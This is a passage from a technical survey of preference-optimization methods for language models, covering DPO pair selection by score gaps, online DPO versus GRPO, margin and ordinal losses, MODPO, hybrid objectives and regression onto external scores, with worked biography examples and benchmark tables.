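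Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18 percent on AlpacaEval when each training pair matched a response scoring two standard deviations above the mean with one scoring two below. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave a win rate about three points lower. When the rejected response scored one standard deviation above the mean, so that both responses were good, the win rate was 34.63 percent.

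Results from pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest also stopped improving, and often got worse, as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest grows from 2.3 standard deviations to 5.5, so the pairs contain increasingly unusual responses. Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the winner from all the samples but the loser from only five of them.

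Other experiments give different answers:

- *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, for image generation, the largest gap among four samples trained best and the smallest worst.
- He and colleagues, using scores from 0 to 9, found that gaps of 2 or 3 beat gaps of 1 by 1.29 points on average and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42 points.
- Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raised the minimum gap from 1 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. The AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 percent, although the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815.
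- Matrenok and colleagues found several cases in which DPO did better on random pairs than on best against worst.

The results probably disagree partly because the responses came from different sources. Xiao and colleagues sampled only from the policy, whereas He and colleagues also used a pool of other models, so the loser in a pair with a large score gap may often be unlike anything the policy writes. The result of Tsai and colleagues is harder to interpret because the number of pairs changed with the gap and they ran each setting only once, but it suggests that a few clear pairs can be as useful as many doubtful ones. A sensible default is to use pairs whose score gap is larger than the noise in the score and whose loser the policy could plausibly have written.

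The level of the scores may matter more than the gap. He and colleagues found that, with the same distribution of gaps, pairs with winners scoring at least 8 outperformed pairs with winners scoring 6 or less by 9.35 points. A developer with an external score can apply this by setting a minimum score for winners. A minimum of 0.8 would remove the pair C over D from the biographies.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also consider what the policy has already learned. They rank pairs by the absolute score gap minus the absolute gap in the policy's implicit rewards, and keep those with the largest difference. These are pairs that the scorer separates clearly but the policy does not. Training on the top 40 percent by this measure worked better than training on pairs selected by either gap alone.

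Ignoring the signs protects against scoring errors. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. The pair would get 11.7 with signs, nearly seven times the average, but it gets 0.7 without them, which is below average. Ignoring the signs can be harmful when the external check is more reliable than the policy, because if the policy strongly prefers a false claim, the pair that would correct it gets a low rank.

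### Ranking lists and mixing criteria

Instead of choosing pairs, a developer can train on the whole list of responses. In the listwise method of Sun and colleagues, the policy's log-ratios define a share for each of the $N$ responses,

$$P_\pi(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta h_\pi(x,y_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\beta h_\pi(x,y_j)\big)}.$$

Each criterion $k$ supplies a target distribution $p^{(k)}$ over the same responses. The developer mixes the targets with weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to one and minimizes

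$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} p^{\lambda}(y_i\mid x)\,\log P_\pi(y_i\mid x),\qquad p^{\lambda}=\sum_k\lambda_k\,p^{(k)}.$$

This is the DPO loss when there are two responses with targets of 1 and 0. With more responses and softer targets, the loss can reflect the sizes of the gaps between scores, and it is lowest when the policy's shares equal the targets.

Mixing targets is not the same as averaging scores. Suppose each target for the biographies is proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/0.25)$.

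| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual score | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Preference score | 0.043 | 0.215 | 0.713 | 0.029 |
| Equal mixture of the two targets | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.037 |
| Target from the averaged scores | 0.217 | 0.437 | 0.293 | 0.053 |

The equal mixture ranks C first because the preference target puts most of its weight on C, while the factual target splits its weight between A and B. Averaging the scores first puts B on top. With mixed targets, B comes first only if the factual weight is between about 59 and 66 percent, a much narrower range than with averaged scores. A developer who wants a compromise between criteria should therefore combine the scores before making the target.

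Sun and colleagues vary the weights during training and propose changing them at inference to suit different users. This works only if the policy receives the weights as an input. Otherwise, because the loss is linear in the target, training with random weights amounts to training with their average.

Their method beat DPO on all four models they tested, by 1.0 to 4.8 points averaged over six benchmarks. On Llama 3.2-1B, it scored 46.23 and DPO scored 43.69. Training on helpfulness alone or honesty alone, apparently with the same model, gave about 45.6, so most of the gain seems to come from using lists rather than mixing criteria. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they are a poor measure of how well a model balances conflicting criteria.

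### Online DPO against GRPO

The strongest evidence for training on pairs comes from a comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta. They took maths problems from NuminaMath and chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and used Athene-RM-8B as the reward model. The table gives accuracy on three maths benchmarks and results on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
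|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

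Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other on all three maths benchmarks. In chat, online DPO led on AlpacaEval and GRPO led on Arena-Hard, but online DPO led on both when the judge was an older GPT-4 model. Updating the generating model only every 100 steps was enough for maths but made chat training unstable.

Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct maths answer with every wrong one and got about the same results as with one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss to this version made no substantial difference either.

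They also trained single models on both kinds of task with online DPO, using the verifier for maths and the reward model for chat.

| Training data | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

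Chat training alone lowered Math500 accuracy by 12 points from the starting model's 47.4, and chat training after maths training erased the maths gains. Training on both together kept nearly all the maths improvement and gave slightly better chat results than chat training alone. The chat advantage may partly come from more training, because the chat-only run used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, while the joint run used 50,000 chat prompts and could run for up to 15,000 steps. As in the single-task runs, no response had two scores that could conflict.

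### How much of the gap came from stale data

Offline DPO did worse than GRPO on every benchmark, which could be because it trains on old responses or because it trains on pairs. Online DPO separates the two explanations, since it also trains on pairs but samples new responses. Moving from offline to online DPO closed 76 percent of the gap to GRPO on Arena-Hard and 85 percent on AMC23, and online DPO outperformed GRPO on the other three benchmarks. The pairwise form therefore explains little or none of the difference in these experiments.

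For maths, this is what the algebra predicts. Suppose $m$ of $K$ responses are correct and $n$ are wrong. The advantages in GRPO are then $\sqrt{n/m}$ for each correct response and $-\sqrt{m/n}$ for each wrong one. Without clipping, the average update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\Big(\overline{\nabla\log\pi}_{\text{correct}}-\overline{\nabla\log\pi}_{\text{wrong}}\Big),$$

where the bars are averages over the correct and wrong responses. This is an average over all pairs of one correct and one wrong response. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this to prove that the GRPO and DPO updates differ only in how much weight they give each pair. A pass/fail score contains no sizes for the conversion to lose.

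The chat scores were graded, but they came from a reward model, so Lanchantin and colleagues did not test a graded external score such as the share of supported claims. In Matrenok and colleagues' coding experiment, which used graded scores, DPO performed somewhat worse than a method that used the scores directly. Together, the two studies suggest that converting scores to pairs has almost no effect on performance for pass/fail checks but may reduce it for graded ones.

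Offline and online DPO also differed in more than staleness, since only online DPO updated its reference model during training in the maths runs. Moderately old data can also be harmless. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a model of about one billion parameters, GRPO with clipped probability ratios lost nothing on responses up to 32 updates old. Without them, it lost 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

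It is less obvious why new responses help for chat than for maths. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on a fixed set of preferences can't provide new information about what people prefer, however many responses it scores. A verifier or fact-checker can add information because each verdict depends on a reference answer or on evidence outside the preference data. Online sampling should therefore be especially useful with an external score.

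### How the method fails

**All responses get the same score.** If every response to a prompt passes or every response fails, the prompt gives no pair to train on. About half of the NuminaMath samples in the joint training run dropped out for this reason. With four responses per prompt, a problem that the policy solves 5 percent of the time gives no pair in 81 percent of cases. The remaining data therefore contain too few of the easiest and hardest problems. A high or rising share of skipped prompts is a sign of this problem.

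Sampling until one response passes can make the data worse. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck maths responses that a verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28 percent of the responses to prompts that needed two attempts to produce both a pass and a fail, and 49 percent for prompts that needed five to eight. Going from 2 to 16 samples per prompt tripled the number of training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its average maths score fell from 21.7 to 20.7. A developer can detect this problem by auditing accepted responses separately for easy and hard prompts.

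**Noise can reverse small gaps.** Suppose each factual score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If two responses have a true gap of 0.05, the pair is then mislabeled 24 percent of the time. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one makes this worse, because it selects for errors. Among four equally accurate responses, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.10, and among 16 it is 0.18. A minimum gap that works for four samples may be too low for 16.

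Researchers can detect the problem before training by scoring the same responses twice and counting how many labels change. During training, the loss on such pairs may barely fall, as Xiao and colleagues found when they paired the highest-scoring response with one that was nearly as good.

**The winners share an irrelevant trait.** He et al. built pairs in which every winner came from another model and every loser from the model in training. Training on these pairs lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 16.9 to 15.9. The average after training was 23.4 with the sources reversed and 29.4 when both sources supplied winners and losers. He et al. suspect that the model learned to recognize a response's source instead of its quality. One warning sign is that the loss falls quickly while the external score on new prompts does not improve.

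Before training, a developer can check how well a single trait, such as source, length or layout, predicts the winner. LLM-jp-4's developers dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A link between a trait and winning can also appear during training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, short responses were at first more likely to be correct, and some online DPO runs collapsed into extremely short answers with lower validation reward. Updating the reference model along with the generating model reduced the risk of collapse.

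## Putting the score inside a preference objective

A developer who uses the fact-checker to label pairs discards the raters' labels on those pairs and keeps only the order of the scores. The developer can instead keep the raters' labels and include the size of the score gap in the loss. Researchers proposed several ways to do this in 2023 and 2024, most of which subtract a number inside the DPO loss.

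### Deriving the margin

The derivation follows that of DPO with one change. Suppose the policy should maximize $r_p(x,y)+\alpha R(x,y)$, where $r_p$ is the unknown reward behind the raters' choices, $R$ is the external score and $\alpha$ is the weight on the score. The best policy for this total reward satisfies

$$r_p(x,y)+\alpha R(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The raters' labels depend only on $r_p$, so the next step is to move the score to the other side:

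$$r_p(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)-\alpha R(x,y).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two preference rewards matters. The partition function cancels as before, which leaves the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l)\big]-\alpha\big[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The subtracted quantity is called a margin. If the winner also has the higher score, the margin is positive and the policy needs a larger difference in log-ratios to reach the same loss. If the winner has the lower score, the margin is negative and a smaller difference is enough. The score is inside $\sigma$ with the log-ratios, so it changes the gradient.

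Suppose raters choose C, the fluent but mostly wrong biography, over B in 60 percent of comparisons. The preference gap between C and B is then $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or +0.405. The fact-checker gives C 0.40 and B 0.90, so the score gap is −0.5. With $\alpha=1$ the total is −0.095, and the loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios equals this total. If $\beta=0.25$ and the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the trained policy is about 1.5 times as likely to produce B as C. Plain DPO on the same labels would make C about five times as likely as B.

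The weight $\alpha$ sets how much preference one unit of score is worth. The two biographies tie at $\alpha=0.81$. For a rise of 0.1 in the share of supported claims to outweigh a 60–40 split among raters, $\alpha$ must be more than 4.

This result depends on having some labels that favor each response. Every label pushes the policy toward the response it favors, and the margin only changes how hard it pushes. At the start of training, a label for C has a gradient weight of 0.38 and a label for B has a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.5 each in DPO. Six labels for C and four for B therefore add up to a small push toward B. If all ten labels favor C, the policy moves toward C whatever $\alpha$ is, only more slowly. With only one label per pair, the score can reverse a preference only if the policy learns the same trade-off from many similar pairs.

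With the margin, the loss reflects the size of the score gap but not the level of the scores. Adding 0.3 to both scores in a pair leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss still excludes responses outside the pairs.

### Margins from the strength of a preference

Meta used a margin to train the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Its raters marked the better response and also said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The loss was

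$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big),$$

where $m$ depended on the grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, report that Meta experimented with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades. Lambert describes a version for responses that raters grade one at a time, in which a 5 against a 2 gives a margin of 3.

This loss has the same form as the one derived above, but its margin comes from the same raters who chose the winner. The margin is never negative, so it cannot favor the loser. It is meant to make the reward model separate clear pairs by more than doubtful ones. The grades contain useful information. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, on the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7 percent of pairs graded "significantly better" but on only 54.7 percent of pairs in the lowest grade. The margin improved accuracy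 on clearly different responses but also pushed the scores toward the extremes.

Later work found the margin less useful. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference and used that as the margin. On the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly because the reward gaps were already large. It worked better with soft labels, which give the preferred response a win probability below one. Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of reward models after seeing diminishing improvements as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert notes that using the strength of preferences has not become standard practice.

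*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) moved the margin from the reward model's loss to the policy's. The offset is $\alpha$ times an increasing function of the gap between the two responses' scores. In most of the paper's experiments, this function is a logarithm, which is negative for any gap smaller than 1. The table shows the effect on two pairs of biographies if the fact-checker supplies both the labels and the offset. The last three columns give the gradient weight at the start of training, with $\alpha=1$.

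| Pair | Score gap | DPO | Offset equal to the gap | Offset equal to the log of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

A pair whose responses differ by one claim in twenty counts nearly as much as a pair with a meaningful difference when the offset is the score gap itself, but hardly at all when the offset is the gap's logarithm. For scores between 0 and 1, the logarithmic offset therefore works mainly by giving close pairs less weight, much like a soft version of the minimum score gap that a developer can set when choosing pairs.

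Amini and colleagues first repeated the film-review experiment from the original DPO work, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. For each method, they trained policies with 14 values of $\beta$ and sampled from each policy twice, which gave 28 results. They then identified the Pareto front, which contains every result that no other result beats on both reward and KL divergence. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, the offset method supplied 100, 66 and 100 percent of the results on the front. The logarithm also mattered here, since policies trained with it reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while policies with the raw gap as the offset needed about 1 to reach the same reward.

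A second experiment trained GPT-Neo-2.7B to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset method cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were much closer. This suggests that the size of the gap is most useful when pairs are scarce, perhaps because a larger dataset lets the policy infer the sizes from many similar comparisons.

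The results were weaker when people supplied the scores. On summaries of Reddit posts that raters had graded on a seven-point scale, the offset method beat DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so only the 62 percent result is clearly different from an even split. In all three experiments the preference labels were derived from the scores, so the method was never tested on pairs where the two disagree.

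### Learning the margins from graded labels

The values 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Llama 2 were a guess, and so were the alternatives that other developers tried. One alternative multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the grade, and another treated the grades as win probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these follows from a model of how people assign grades, and that developers have to choose new numbers whenever the grading scale changes.

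They replace the guesses with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. A set of thresholds divides the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and training learns the thresholds along with the reward model. If $s$ is the reward gap between two responses and a grade covers the interval from $a$ to $b$, the probability that a rater gives that grade is

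$$\sigma(b-s)-\sigma(a-s).$$

Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and "significantly better" covers gaps above 3. For a true gap of 1, the model predicts that raters will choose "slightly better" 24 percent of the time, "better" 26 percent and "significantly better" 12 percent. It predicts that they will call the responses equal 20 percent of the time and prefer the other one 18 percent of the time.

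Ordinal regression limits how far a weak preference pushes two rewards apart. For a label of "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, the middle of that label's interval, and rises if the gap grows further. Only the highest grade has no upper limit. With a margin loss, every label pushes the rewards apart without limit, because the loss always falls as the gap grows. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if the model puts every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the ordinal loss further. They prevent this by penalizing large thresholds.

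They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets with seven grades. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks the better response first. The ordinal version in the table assumes the thresholds are symmetric around zero.

| Starting model and dataset | Margin | Scaled loss | Soft labels | Ordinal regression |
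|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 |

Ordinal regression was never worse than the margin here, but it beat the best of the three older methods in only half the rows. None of the older methods was reliably the best, which is a reason to learn the numbers instead of choosing them.

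The advantage is clearer for predicting how strong a preference is. On 448 held-out pairs, ordinal regression predicted the exact grade 29.7 percent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 percent of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the three older reward models after training. The best of these came within one grade 48.7 percent of the time but predicted the exact grade only 16.1 percent of the time, hardly more than the 14 percent expected from random guessing among seven grades.

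They also report that the mean reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87 percent compared with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Part of that drop may come from a smaller reward scale, since rewards have no fixed unit and the penalty on thresholds discourages large ones. The number of wrongly ranked pairs, which does not depend on the scale, fell by 35 percent.

The same loss would work for training a policy if $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios replaced the reward gap. Afsharrad and colleagues write down this version but don't test it. It would also measure only how strongly raters prefer one response to another, and measuring that more precisely doesn't help a developer who thinks the raters are wrong about a pair such as C and B.

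### Letting the score oppose the label

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced a method that can oppose the raters. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) takes its labels from one source and its margin from another. With a weight $w_p$ on preference and $w_s$ on the score, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_p}\Big(\beta\big[h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l)\big]-w_s\big[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big).$$

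This is the margin loss from the start of the section with $\alpha=w_s/w_p$ and $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/w_p$. Equal weights of 0.5 give $\alpha=1$, as in the example of C and B, but they also double the effective $\beta$, so B ends up 1.2 times as likely as C instead of 1.5 times. Changing the weights therefore also changes how closely the policy stays to the reference model.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the margin does not limit which preferences the policy can represent, because for any preference reward there is a policy that fits it after the margin is subtracted. MODPO adds two lines of code to DPO. Each weighting of the two signals needs its own training run, and together the runs trace out the possible compromises between them.

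The first task was to answer provocative questions both helpfully and harmlessly. To keep the test controlled, two existing reward models supplied all the labels and also judged the results. MODPO did at least as well overall as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards, although reinforcement learning was slightly better at harmlessness, perhaps because a policy can become harmless by refusing to answer. MODPO also outperformed DPO trained on both sets of labels with weighted losses. That version of DPO averages two binary labels, while MODPO subtracts the difference in score between the two responses and so takes the size of that difference into account.

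The second task is closer to the biographies. A Llama-7B model answered questions from a Wikipedia passage, with human preferences as the labels. In one version, the margin came from a factuality model that scores each part of a sentence +1 if it has no factual error and −1 if it has one. MODPO again outperformed reinforcement learning at a similar KL divergence. Training each policy took 9.4 GPU-hours with MODPO and 34.0 with reinforcement learning. However, Zhou and colleagues judged the answers with the same reward models they had used in training, so a policy that exploited those models' errors would also have scored well.

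In the example answers, the policy sometimes copied whole passages from the source when the weight on preference was small. Copying reliably avoids factual errors, so training on a factuality score can reward it even when readers didn't ask for copied text.

MODPO can also train on a score without preference labels. A developer samples pairs and labels them at random, which makes the average preference gap zero. The loss is then lowest when $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios equals the weighted score gap. Later methods fit the same target with a squared error. Zhou and colleagues used random labels to train on three scores, for relevance, factuality and completeness, and got a better set of trade-offs among them than with reinforcement learning.

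### Hybrid Preference Optimization

In 2024, Badrinath and colleagues introduced Hybrid Preference Optimization, which they later renamed Unified Preference Optimization. This method instead leaves the preference loss unchanged and adds a second term that makes the policy imitate high-scoring responses more strongly than low-scoring ones. They motivate it partly with their sorting argument about the number of comparisons in a complete ranking.

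Badrinath and colleagues start from the same total reward as the margin loss but replace the score with an advantage, $A(x,y)=R(x,y)-V(x)$, where $V(x)$ estimates the score that a response to the prompt $x$ would usually get. $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it does not change the best policy. If they had only put this advantage into the Bradley-Terry model, $V(x)$ would have canceled and left the margin loss again.

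Instead, they consider the policy that would be best for the score alone, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\lambda A(x,y))$. The trained policy can move toward it by raising the probability of the responses that it would produce. Nobody can sample from this ideal policy directly, but a developer can weight the responses already in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\exp\big(\lambda A(x,y)\big)\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

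The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the added term, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weights depend on the score. The weights are exact only if the responses come from the reference model, but preference datasets usually contain responses from people and other models. The policy that minimizes the sum of the two losses also may not maximize the total reward, so the margin loss is closer to the original objective.

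GRPO can estimate the usual score for a prompt by averaging over a group of responses, but a preference dataset often has only two responses per prompt. Badrinath and colleagues therefore train a value head, a small extra output on the language model, to predict $V(x)$ from the prompt. They train it by expectile regression, which minimizes a squared error with different weights for errors in the two directions:

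$$\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}[R<V]\big|\,\big(R-V\big)^2.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[R<V]$ is 1 if the score is below the prediction and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, both kinds of error count equally and the best prediction is the mean, which is 0.65 for the four biographies. With $\tau=0.9$, predicting too low is penalized nine times as heavily as predicting too high, so the best prediction rises to 0.87. The advantage then compares a response with a good response to the prompt instead of an average one.

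Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled responses from the preference dataset and compute their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.
2. Score each response and predict $V(x)$ with the value head.
3. Update the value head with the expectile loss, without letting this update change the language model itself.
4. Compute the advantages, add the weighted likelihood term to the preference loss and update the policy.

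The policy never has to generate new responses during training. The additions take about ten lines of code, and the later version of the paper reports a measured overhead of no more than 0.4 percent of training time.

With $V=0.65$ and $\lambda=5$, the biographies have these weights:

| Response | Score | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 4.48 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.49 |
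| C | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.22 |

The weight depends on each response's own score, so two good responses both get high weights and two bad ones both get low weights. A margin would treat these two pairs alike. But no weight is negative, so the added term never directly lowers the probability of C. It only makes the policy imitate C about twelve times less strongly than B. If a dataset contains only C and D for some prompt, the term still weakly trains the policy to write bad biographies.

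### What the hybrid experiments found

Badrinath and colleagues trained five models, three from the Pythia family with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama models with 7 and 13 billion. Their preference loss was Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from responses that are individually labeled good or bad. The external score combined two checks:

- The reading-level score is 1 for text at or below a fourth-grade level and falls to 0 at the ninth grade.
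- The safety score comes from a classifier that looks for toxicity, obscenity, threats and similar content.

Safety had 95 percent of the weight and reading level had 5 percent.

The table shows the results for Llama-13B as percentages. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each response was better than the dataset's preferred response, considering helpfulness, safety and conciseness. The unsafe rate is the share of the 5 percent most toxic prompts for which the classifier rated the policy's response as less safe than the dataset's preferred response.

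| Method | Uses the scores | GPT-4 comparison | Unsafe | Above ninth grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | no | 41.4 | 12.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | no | 36.1 | 17.5 | 28.9 |
| KTO | no | 41.8 | 12.2 | 35.7 |
| Offline PPO | no | 47.3 | 11.6 | 31.6 |
| Hybrid | yes | 44.4 | 10.5 | 24.4 |
| Added term alone | yes | 30.6 | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| KTO with weighted losses | yes | 41.7 | 16.9 | 27.1 |
| MODPO | yes | 0.0 | 11.1 | 47.7 |

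The hybrid did better than KTO on all three measures, but the intervals for the first two overlap heavily. The GPT-4 figures are uncertain by about 4 points in each direction, and the unsafe rates for these two methods by the same amount or slightly more. The width of those intervals implies roughly 190 test cases, so the difference between 10.5 and 12.2 percent is about three responses. Changing $\lambda$ from 8.5 to 10 raised the hybrid's unsafe rate from 8.5 to 14.8 percent, a much larger difference than its advantage over KTO.

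DPO, KTO and offline PPO were trained without the safety or reading-level scores. A method trained on a score should do better on that score than methods that were not, so these comparisons show only that the added term has some effect. Offline PPO still had the highest result in the GPT-4 comparison.

The next table gives the results for all five models, in the order starting model / KTO / hybrid.

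| Model | Unsafe | Above ninth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.8 / 23.8 / 19.5 | 25.2 / 29.9 / 26.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13.8 / 15.3 / 17.9 | 26.4 / 34.2 / 26.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.5 / 12.2 / 10.5 | 22.9 / 36.3 / 25.0 |
| Llama-7B | 14.8 / 16.9 / 11.6 | 26.4 / 37.5 / 26.7 |
| Llama-13B | 12.2 / 12.2 / 10.5 | 26.0 / 35.7 / 24.4 |

Pythia-2.8B became less safe with the hybrid than with KTO, even though safety had nearly all the weight, but none of the safety differences between the two methods is larger than the uncertainty. The evidence is much better for reading level, where the intervals for the hybrid and KTO do not overlap for four of the five models. But the hybrid mostly kept reading level where it started, while KTO made the text harder to read.

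This pattern could arise without the scores. Every weight in the added term is positive, so the term also works as ordinary supervised training on the dataset's responses, which tends to limit how much a model changes. Training with KTO or DPO made Pythia-6.9B ramble, with about half of its responses more than five times as long as the dataset's preferred ones, while the hybrid's responses stayed about as long as those in the dataset. To separate the effect of the scores from that of supervised training, a developer could repeat the training with the same weight on every response.

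A smaller experiment, in which Badrinath and colleagues trained Llama-13B with reading level as the only external score, shows more directly that the score can steer the policy. The average response fell to a grade level of 7.6, compared with 9.4 for KTO, and 48.7 percent fewer responses were above the ninth-grade level. The GPT-4 result was 45.5, so quality did not noticeably decline. The first version's ablations also support combining the two losses. The added term alone, with the preference label included in the reward, gave the safest and simplest text but won only 30.6 percent of the GPT-4 comparisons.

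The ablation against MODPO should have been the most informative comparison because both methods use the same scores, but the MODPO run collapsed and the model began to write only in German. Its score of zero in the GPT-4 comparison therefore doesn't show that the method itself fails. In the later version of the paper, MODPO reached 38.8 on the same model without collapsing, so the first result probably came from the settings or the implementation.

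The later version also makes the test fairer by adding more baselines that train on the scores, including a version of offline PPO, and comparing them with the hybrid over a range of weights on safety and reading level. On Llama-13B, the hybrid gave better trade-offs between the two and trained without the exploding losses that sometimes affected the other methods. With a revised measure of safety, Pythia-2.8B was safer with the hybrid than with KTO. This reverses the earlier result and is another sign that the original safety figures were weak evidence.

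Both the hybrid and MODPO still require a search for good weights. Badrinath and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the weight on an objective and the model's result on the matching measure, so a developer who doubles the weight on factual accuracy cannot predict how much more accurate the model will become. The practical procedure is to train several policies with different weights, measure preference and the external score separately on new prompts, and choose among the results.

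## Fitting the model to the score by regression

A margin changes how strongly each preference label affects the policy, but raters still determine which response the policy learns to favor. Regression does not need the label. The developer calculates how much more or less likely the best policy would make a response, given its score, and trains the policy to match that amount by minimizing a squared error. Raters' preferences count only if the developer includes them in the score, for example by averaging the fact-checker's score with a learned preference score.

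### Matching score differences

The derivation begins where DPO's does. The best policy for a score $R$ satisfies $R(x,y)=\beta h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting this equation for one response from the same equation for another removes the partition function:

$$\beta\big[h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big]=R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2).$$

DPO needs the Bradley-Terry model at this point because it knows only which response won. A developer with scores already knows the right-hand side, so the loss can compare the two sides directly:

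$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\Big(\beta\big[h_\pi(x,y_1)-h_\pi(x,y_2)\big]-\big[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

This loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios equals the score gap divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and the fact-checker's scores, the target is 0.5 for A over B and 5.5 for A over C. If the reference model gives the biographies equal probability, the trained policy is about 1.6 times as likely to write A as B and about 245 times as likely to write A as C.

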